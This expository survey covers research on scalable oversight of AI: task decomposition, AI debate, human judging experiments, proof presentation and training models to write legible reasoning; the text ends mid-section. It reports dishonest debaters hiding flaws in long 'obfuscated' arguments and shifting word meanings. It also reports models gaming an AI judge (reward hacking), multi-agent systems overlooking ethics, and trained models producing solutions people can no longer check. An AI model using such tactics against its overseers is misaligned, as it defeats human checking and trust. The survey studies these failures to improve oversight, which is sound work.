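The trained models used up to ten levels of helpers to solve tasks much harder than those in their training. They also handled texts too long for one copy to read. When the subtasks could run at the same time, they finished up to 2.5 times as fast as a single model. Copies with little context can therefore do together what one can't do alone, as supporters of HCH had hoped.

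But some of these tasks divide neatly. In one test, the model has to craft an item from ingredients, some of which it has to craft first. The recipes determine how the task is divided, and a program can check every item. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives each of a million steps to a separate call to a language model. The task was already a sequence of steps, so the researchers only had to decide how many to give each call.

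In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding helpers for solving their subtasks doesn't show whether those were the right subtasks, so they add a separate reward for splitting. The subtasks form a tree, and the smallest ones are its leaves. If the whole task succeeds, each act of delegation earns a reward equal to the share of leaves it led to. For example, an agent earns 0.4 for delegating to a helper whose branch contains four of the ten leaves. If the whole task fails, every delegation earns zero.

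Their full method beat earlier recursive models by 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another. Most of the gain came from teaching the model to write, before its helpers start, the criteria for judging them. The reward for splitting tasks added little when subtasks were nearly independent, and helped more when they depended on one another.

That reward is a crude measure of how good a split is. By its formula, a model that hands the whole question to a single helper gets full credit if the helper succeeds, because that branch contains every leaf. The reward also depends on knowing whether the final answer is right. Lyu and colleagues can check this in their benchmarks, but an overseer needs to split the question because they can't check the final answer.

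In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose training a very capable model to divide tasks into parts that people, or an AI system with human-level judgement, can assess. The proposal depends on the assumption that if the parts are acceptable to people, the whole will be too. They call this hypothesis part-to-complete generalization, and ask for experiments to measure how far it holds.

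Their example is booking a table for a group. The parts are asking one person for their favourite restaurants, finding a restaurant that suits everyone, and making a reservation. A judge would approve each part. A good plan asks everyone, finds the overlap and then books one table. A bad plan books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for the overlap, so if five friends name three restaurants each, it makes 15 bookings. Every part of the bad plan works as promised, and only the order is wrong.

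Someone therefore has to check how the parts fit together, and smaller parts can make this harder. Mai and colleagues advise against subtasks much simpler than what a person can handle, because simpler parts leave more of the logic to the step that combines them. They also suggest allowing only simple kinds of combination, or asking the judge to assess a summary of the whole plan. Their project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, treats the gap between parts and whole as one of the central open questions.

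An experiment with people suggests that the gap can be large. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. People recruited online then answered the roughly one in five subtasks on which the model was less than 80% confident, and the model combined the answers into a final one. Participants could see the whole list of subtasks, so they had more context than Ought's judges.

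The researchers used this method only on questions that the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions whose answers people could look up. It fell by about 42 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The participants were not experts, and even a small piece of a hard physics problem may require knowledge of physics. The 122 test questions came from eight datasets, so each of these figures is based on few questions.

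Splitting made no difference in any of the three datasets about deception, and Xu and colleagues found out why. Participants were supposed to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but the model divided up the conversation's topic instead. If the conversation was about gardening, people got questions about gardening. They could have answered all of them correctly without anyone considering whether the AI was being deceptive. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still listed as open problems how to split a check without losing its purpose and which tasks to split at all.

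AI systems that divide up work can also lose sight of its purpose. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes simulated consultancies in which agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, contributed to a proposal without considering whether it was ethical. Single agents given the whole problem always considered the ethics. Adding a reviewer could make things worse, because each agent assumed that ethics was someone else's responsibility.

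Some parts of a task are also hard to split further. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). The question is short, but answering it takes a good understanding of the field. A judge who overrates the experiment's relevance can make the entire safety assessment wrong. The assessment may also rest on several studies that share a flaw, which nobody would notice by judging each study separately. Splitting still helps if every part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is true in AI alignment research.

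## Letting two AI systems pick the step a person checks

Ought needed several judges for every step of a claim tree, and one failed step was enough to reject the whole argument. In a debate, a person judges only one step, and two AI systems that understand the argument better than the person does choose which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing what it does with that input. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, where the function calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different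 version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, and doesn't have to read the change.

### One path through the argument

Harth describes an idealised form of debate. The first debater answers a question and explains the answer in a list of statements. The second debater points to one statement on the list. The first debater then either explains that statement in the same way or ends the debate and lets the judge try to verify it. The first debater wins only if the judge verifies the statement, so the second debater wins if the judge can't tell whether it is true.

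Every explanation includes an extra statement that the others together imply the claim, so the second debater can attack an inference as well as a fact. Ought's experts could not do this in the argument about the film banned in China, where each subclaim was acceptable on its own but together they did not imply the claim.

In a debate about whether there are infinitely many primes, the first debater might answer yes, because anyone with a finite list of primes can construct a prime that isn't on it. The second debater disputes that. The first debater explains that multiplying all the primes on the list and adding 1 gives a number N, which has a prime factor p that is not on the list. The second debater disputes that p is not on the list. The first debater explains that every prime on the list divides N − 1, and that no prime divides two neighbouring whole numbers. The second debater disputes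 the claim about neighbouring numbers, and the first debater ends the debate there. The judge can verify that claim with school arithmetic, because multiples of a prime are always at least two apart.

In Harth's model, each statement s has a difficulty d(s), which measures how hard it is for this particular judge to verify. A statement can be easy to understand and still have a high difficulty, as with the claim that a finite list of primes is never complete. The difficulty of a whole path is the difficulty of its final statement, since the judge verifies nothing else. The first debater looks for the explanation that leads to the easiest ending, while the second debater heads for the hardest part of whatever explanation the first one gives. If both play perfectly, the difficulty D(s) of a debate about s is

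An explanation's score is the highest D among its statements. D(s) is the smaller of d(s) and the lowest score of any explanation of s.

This gives debate an advantage over HCH, in which people must find the answer as well as justify it. Suppose a true answer has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of them easy, and a person in HCH has time to check 100 at random. That person has a 1% chance of finding the easy explanation, while a debater who already knows it can use it at once. People in HCH could keep trying, but Harth sees no guarantee that finding a proof and understanding one become harder at the same rate.

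Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. An argument with 1,024 starting premises and two premises per conclusion has 2,047 statements. A debate gets from the main claim to a starting premise in ten rounds and shows the judge 20 of the statements below the main claim, along with ten statements about what implies what. With four premises per conclusion, ten rounds lead to one of more than a million starting premises, and the judge sees 40 statements. The debaters don't have to write out the rest of the argument either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in terms an AI system can judge, but too long for any AI system to write out in full in terms a person can judge.

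Reading one path tells the judge about the other paths only if the debaters choose well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a debate in which one system argues for a holiday in Alaska and the other for Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an express service takes two weeks, and the debate ends. The judge never hears about the heat, the jet lag or the cost of the flight. But if the Alaska system is good at predicting which objections will succeed, its choice of the passport suggests that the other objections would have failed too. A debater that doesn't know where the flaw is gives no such evidence. If one of 1,024 premises is false and the second debater chooses at random in every round, the debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false premise.

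The judge may still need to understand unfamiliar concepts to check the final statement. Harth stresses that a statement is more than its wording. "p is not on the list" means nothing to a judge who doesn't know what p and N are, and a final statement may need any amount of earlier context. The debate about primes could end on a statement that needs none. A debate about malpractice might end on whether the surgeon had a good reason to wait, which is one short sentence, but the judge would need the facts of the case and some sense of what counts as a good reason. Harth's measure d(s) includes this difficulty because it is defined for the particular judge, but the model doesn't reduce it. A debater can avoid it only if some explanation ends in statements that this judge can already verify.

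### Words that change their meaning

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a test of debate that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019 with people in all the roles. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, partly because the problems use concepts that confuse judges. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

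Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to stall. The team therefore made each debater support a position with two to four claims, and had both debaters narrow the argument to one disputed claim. It also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so that catching a single lie would settle the debate.

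A claim and its support had to fit into 250 characters, and such short statements are often ambiguous. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can list 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each list is defensible because "between" can include the endpoints, but the debater has counted 5 twice, and there are only four primes up to 10.

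The trick is harder to expose when the concepts are less familiar. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because the air no longer pushes any water aside. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the part under attack. An honest debater could not reliably explain the switch within the space allowed, and the judge had to compare two rounds to follow the explanation.

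The proposed solution is cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose a meaning to protect that part. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers no, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

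People can't be copied as AI systems easily can, so in the human experiments a debater who got a surprising answer could go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answers the question, but had not tested it. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that later human experiments left out cross-examination and calls for research into whether its benefit can be reproduced.

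Cross-examination makes a debater keep to one meaning of a word, but the judge still has to understand that meaning. It works best when the dispute is about which of two familiar things the word refers to, as in the example of the ice and the air.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The same team then found a problem it could not fix, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater gives a long argument with very few false steps, and neither debater knows which steps are false. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

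Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater could reliably identify a false one only if it could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is the kind of problem where flaws stay hidden.

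A dishonest debater can use formal logic to build such an argument on any subject. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater supports F with two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in a similar way, so that a true claim gives two true ones and a false claim gives one true and one false. After ten rounds in all, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

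In a debate held in ordinary language, the dishonest debater picks subclaims that sound relevant and would be about 50% likely if the answer were wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. Barnes once built one unintentionally while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. On the honest side, she knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

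The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Two honest arguments in the experiments had about 30 statements each when the debaters had expanded less than half of them. To side with the honest debater on a single statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater claims that a flaw is unlikely, the other claims that there must be one somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

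One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the argument is suspicious in this way. Barnes and Christiano expect that the honest debater often couldn't explain the suspicion. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems, for example, may feel that an approach will get messy, but that feeling comes from practice and doesn't break down into steps.

They trace the whole problem to concepts. An expert can be rightly 90% sure of an answer because of concepts that shorten the reasoning, which the expert may trust from long experience. But the expert may be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check and that justifies the same confidence. When the debaters have to argue in the layperson's terms, the expert's concepts may no longer help in finding the flaw. Debate was supposed to spare people from working through the whole argument. On this view,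 it does so only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks debate may not need arguments that break down into checkable steps. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), he assumes instead that every bad argument has a flaw that someone can explain to a person, and that no good reply to the explanation exists. A good plan could then win even if nobody could prove from simple premises that it is good, because its defender would have an answer to every objection. The honest side would have much less to do. But one of the debaters would still have to find the flaw, and the long physics arguments were a problem because neither debater could.

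### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover, whom they call Alice, answers a question and splits up the argument for her answer. The estimator, Bob, only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a few points if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
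2. Alice declares Bob's probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim according to Bob's new probabilities, and works out what this means for the claim they came from. Alice gains points, and Bob loses them, if the result differs from his old probability in the direction she predicted.
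5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and the program compares the verdict with Bob's last probability.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 90% probability and Alice says this is too high. If his probabilities for the subclaims then imply only 60% for the claim, she gains 0.3 times that round's stakes on average. Bob can avoid this by giving wrong probabilities that are consistent with each other, but then the person catches him in the last round. Because the stakes rise each round, an honest Alice then wins more than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

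Suppose Alice's argument is obfuscated. She splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which one. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing, because under these rules she, not Bob, has to point to an error.

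The same rules let Bob attack good arguments. Suppose a true claim needs all five of its subclaims. Bob can give each subclaim a 20% chance of being false, arranged so that exactly one is always false. Each probability is only slightly off, but this arrangement makes the claim certainly false. Alice therefore needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split into subclaims ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

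They give the example of a drug that 400 of 600 published studies found effective. Critics would have to overturn 100 of the 400 favourable studies to remove the majority. If they chose the 100 at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being among them. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study can thus be enough to overturn the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 4. In the claim that needs all five subclaims, a 20% chance was enough, so ρ is 5. In general, an argument that needs all q of its subclaims has a ρ of q, while an argument from accumulated evidence can have a small ρ however many pieces of evidence there are.

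Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can answer every subclaim and finds a stable split, she earns at least a certain average score by being honest, whatever Bob does. They also prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power who holds her average score to at most that amount plus a small margin, and who lowers it in proportion to how often her main answer is wrong. If training finds the best strategies for both, Alice therefore answers nearly all questions correctly. Only the first result requires stability, so an unstable argument leads the method to reject a true claim and doesn't help a false one win.

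These results hold on average over many debates, so a judge could still be misled in any one of them. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for building him requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to produce him some other way. Bob's work also grows steeply with the number of subclaims per claim. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, which came from its definition of stability.

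The method helps least with the kind of argument this problem began with, such as a mathematical proof, in which one false step can ruin everything. The number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With four rounds and a ρ of 2, that is 2⁴ = 16. If every claim needs all five of its subclaims, as in a proof, ρ is 5 and the number is 5⁴ = 625, which is no better than choosing subclaims at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence, such as the drug studies.

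UK AISI's 2025 agenda listed a trial of prover-estimator debate with people as future work. The first full test used only AI systems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model as prover and estimator on questions about long stories, with stronger models in place of the human judge. The method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that carried no information. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the only reason, and that ordinary training may not find the strategies that the theory proves exist. But the models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the results are weak evidence about what stronger models would do. UK AISI also lists as open questions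 whether small changes upset such debates in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments turn up when AI systems debate each other.

### How well people judge debates

Early experiments with simpler forms of debate gave mixed results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues took existing arguments for the right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, and hired professional writers to reply to each argument. Sixteen judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the story. Some saw only short quotations from the story, and others also saw the arguments.

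| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The small difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers rewarded judges for answering only if they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was 13.7% without the arguments and 13.3% with them, which is not a reliable difference either. But these judges could check the story themselves, which an overseer of a long technical argument can't do. Also, nobody narrowed the dispute to a single claim.

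Debate worked better when judges could not read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues showed judges only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after talking to one expert who argued for a wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

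Stories are an easy subject in one respect, because a judge who sees the right quotation usually understands it. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked judges to assess claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who heard only one. None of these experiments shows how well people judge when the deciding quotation is full of terms they have never learned, as it would be in most arguments that overseers need help with. OpenAI's physics debates came closest to testing this, but they revealed the two problems with ambiguity and hidden flaws and did not produce a success rate.

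*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may amplify whatever ability the judge has, which would explain why results differ so much. A judge who can follow a good objection benefits from objections they would never have thought of, while an easily misled judge hears the most misleading arguments a strong debater can find. Debate would then help judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. The paper calls this only an intuition and warns that the range between success and failure could be wide.

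It also describes an informal debate that shows how a judge can fall below the threshold without lacking intelligence. Two computer scientists debated a question from their field in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so chose the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

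Recent tests with AI judges support the conjecture. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) tested debate on problems in programming, logic and mathematics, and found that it beat advice from a single system only when the judge was capable enough. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained a model without an opponent to satisfy an AI judge on mathematics problems. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem.

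Nobody has measured the threshold for people. It may differ from question to question, so a judge who does well on stories could still be below it on questions about physics or law.

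## Notes, explanations and teaching that help a person follow

A judge who can't follow debates about physics or law may be able to with help, but the right kind of help depends on what makes the argument hard. With notes, the judge doesn't have to keep earlier results in memory. With a clearer layout, the judge doesn't have to work out which claims support which. Teaching can turn an unfamiliar concept into one the judge can use as a single unit.

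### Notes and the order of the steps

Notes should help most when memory is most limited, which is partly why Demiddele chose children aged eight to twelve for an experiment with paper and pencil.

Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, measured the effect in adults with the puzzle Minesweeper. Some squares of a grid hide mines, and each open square shows how many mines are next to it. The researchers used 12 boards, each with 7 × 7 squares and ten mines. Most squares were already open, which left participants 12 to 19 to work out.

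In the first experiment, a program pointed to one hidden square at a time, and the player said whether it held a mine. The program then showed the correct answer. These answers stayed on the board for some players, while others had to remember them. Each player solved half the boards in an order that kept memory load low and half in an order that made it high.

The results cover 103 players, most of whom were right between about 65% and 85% of the time. At the start of a board, when there was little to remember, it made no clear difference whether answers stayed visible. Over the course of a board, the odds of a correct answer fell by about half for players who couldn't see their earlier answers, relative to those who could. The harder order more than halved the odds at the start, enough to lower a player's accuracy from 80% to about 65%. Players recovered from this only if earlier answers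 stayed visible. Notes therefore helped later in a board but couldn't make up for a bad order at the start.

In the second experiment, 55 players chose their own order and could see the numbers only through a 3 × 3 window that they moved with the mouse. They got 92% of squares right on average. This result isn't directly comparable with the first experiment's, partly because the researchers dropped boards on which a player did worse than chance.

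Cheyette and colleagues also built a computer model that solves the boards with limited memory. It lists the arrangements of mines that are still possible, loses some at random if the list gets too long, and tends to start again elsewhere on the board when it expects to lose too many. The model matched the players best with a memory of about 14 bits, and a version with unlimited memory matched them much worse. If two of four squares hold mines, six of the 16 arrangements remain, and recording which six takes about 13 bits. With a fifth square and still two mines, ten of 32 arrangements remain, and recording them takes about 26 bits, far beyond the limit.

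Players who could see every earlier answer still made mistakes, because they had to combine several clues to work out the next square. The program also corrected every answer, so the answers left on the board were always right. But an overseer who writes down a wrong conclusion may rely on it for the rest of the argument.

### Showing the structure of a proof

A proof usually runs as a single sequence of steps from premises to conclusion, and readers have to find its structure themselves. In *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, Ayala-Rincón and Silva describe how proof writers struggle to choose how much detail to include. Readers lose time filling gaps or can't tell why a step is correct when there is too little detail, but they may lose sight of the main idea when there is too much.

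The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed writing proofs as outlines. Each numbered step has its own proof indented beneath it, in smaller numbered steps, so readers can go into as much detail as they want. Uri Leron, a mathematics educator, had proposed a similar format in 1983. The top level of his format gives the main ideas, and each lower level fills in details of the one above. Between levels, the author can explain why the proof is structured this way.

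Leron's example is a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. At the top level, Leron assumes that there are only finitely many such primes and promises a number M that is not divisible by any of them but has a prime factor of the same kind. That would contradict the assumption.

A passage between the levels explains how to find M. A natural first try is to multiply the product of the listed primes by 4 and add 1. For 3, 7 and 11 this gives 925, or 5 × 5 × 37, but 5 and 37 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Adding 3 instead gives 927, which is divisible by 3, a prime already on the list. Leaving 3 out of the product gives 4 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 311, which works, and the lower levels prove that this method always works. A reader could check the proof without this passage, but might not know where M came from.

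In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested Leron's format with 300 students from leading American mathematics departments. Each student read one proof, either in the usual order or in levels, and then answered questions without looking back. Some read the proof about primes, and others read a proof that used familiar calculus to show that zero is the only solution to a certain equation.

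| Question | Usual order | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Equation: choose the better summary | 63% | 76% |
| Equation: explain why claims hold (average of two questions) | 85% | 84% |
| Primes: choose the better summary | 67% | 74% |
| Primes: explain how the proof uses a claim | 54% | 40% |
| Primes: apply the proof to an example | 91% | 63% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically reliable. Levels helped students recognise the outline of the equation proof, but there is no sign that they helped anyone see why a claim follows, which an overseer has to judge at every step.

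The reason may be that a proof in levels jumps around, as 14 of 18 students who read one complained in interviews. One student had forgotten a claim by the time its support appeared and had to keep going back. In the pebble game, white pebbles stand for claims the reader accepts provisionally. A top-down proof makes the reader put down white pebbles and remember which ones still need support. Lamport's layout should reduce the searching because it puts the proof of each step directly below that step.

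Some students could not understand the top-level summary of the proof about primes until they had read the details. Fuller and colleagues suggest that a summary helps readers who already know the methods it mentions and may confuse those who don't. An overseer working outside their own field usually wouldn't know the methods.

One of the students drew arrows from the main claims to their proofs. An argument map provides such arrows from the start, by putting each claim in a box and linking it to the reasons that support it. In the malpractice argument, a map would show that the guideline and the time of the surgeon's order together support the claim that the surgeon broke the guideline. The overseer could mark each box after checking it, so they would not have to remember which ones remain.

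Ought's claim trees were maps of this kind, and its judges still accepted faulty steps, as in the argument about the film banned in China. A map shows which claims are meant to support the main one, but the judge has to notice when a claim doesn't support it.

### Readers who explain each line to themselves

Adding explanation to a proof doesn't always help. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) describes an earlier trial in which students studied a proof on a computer, with highlighted lines and a recorded commentary. These students retained less than those who spent the same time with the plain text, perhaps because they had less need to think the proof through for themselves.

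Hodds and colleagues instead trained students to produce their own explanations. The students read slides on how to find the key idea in each line and explain it using earlier lines or things they already knew. They then saw an example and practised on a proof. The training took about 20 minutes, and they got no feedback.

In the first experiment, 38 students did the training while another 38 read about the history of right-angled triangles. All then studied the proof about primes in its usual order, commented on each line aloud, and took a test with the proof still in front of them. Trained students gave an average of 11.5 real explanations, compared with 5.8 in the other group. They averaged 18.2 out of 28 on the test, compared with 14.2.

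On average, trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher than untrained ones. A standard deviation measures how much students' scores typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 83% of the untrained students. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the time each student spent on the proof.

A second experiment tracked the eyes of 28 students as they read silently. After training, students looked at each point for an average of 301 milliseconds, compared with 276 in the control group. They also moved between lines more often, as mathematicians do when they check how one line follows from another. They scored 7.56 out of 10 on the test, compared with 5.56 in the control group.

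The effect was smaller in a real lecture. First-year students worked alone for 15 minutes with a booklet on either self-explanation or time management. Among the 107 who attended both sessions, those with the self-explanation booklet scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the others straight afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. The training is still worth 15 minutes, because the same habit can help with any later proof.

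All the proofs in these experiments were valid, and the tests measured understanding, so the results don't show that trained readers catch more errors. The students also had the background they needed. The proof about primes requires knowledge only of prime numbers, divisibility and routine algebra. But an overseer who has never learned about nilpotent operators can't explain a line about them from what they already know.

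In both sets of experiments, students' feeling that a proof made sense was a poor guide to how well they understood it. In the first experiment by Hodds and colleagues, trained students made fewer remarks such as "I understand this", although they understood more. In the study by Fuller and colleagues, students who read the proof about primes arranged in levels were about as likely as the others to claim full understanding, but did much worse at applying the proof to an example.

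### Teaching new concepts to chess champions

AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that people have never had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted some of these ideas and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers, z. When it chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers looked for a second list of numbers, v, that separates the chosen continuation from worse ones. Multiplying the matching entries of v and z and adding up the results gives a score, v · z. For the chosen positions z⁺ and the worse ones z⁻, they required

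v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point along the continuations. They reversed this rule for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Among the lists that satisfied the rule, they chose one with few entries other than zero, to leave out whatever was irrelevant. They treated each such v as a concept, and used it to find other positions where the same concept explains AlphaZero's plan.

Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To see which could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They removed 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

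Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to the grandmasters. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
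| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, so the detour had a purpose even though it seems pointless. White could then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

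This is encouraging because the grandmasters learned from examples. Schut and colleagues admit their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, so a definition might have taught the grandmasters less than the examples did.

But the sample was tiny, and no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The final puzzles may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think this less likely with such experienced players. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the study can't separate how teachable a concept was from how well each grandmaster learned.

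The pupils were also among the best-prepared in the world. The researchers chose them because they thought only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn what lies just beyond it. A beginner would probably need to learn a long series of easier concepts first. Some AI concepts may be even harder for people to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside another strong chess model. Their detection was up to 85% accurate in the model's early layers, but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

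The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero as a teacher, because it plays chess better than any human. An overseer learning about transport planning from an AI system has no similar record of success to rely on. If the system teaches a mistaken concept well, the overseer will approve mistaken steps with more confidence than before.

### Training AI systems to be easy to check

AI developers can also train a model to write reasoning that people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

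In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on the model's earlier ones.

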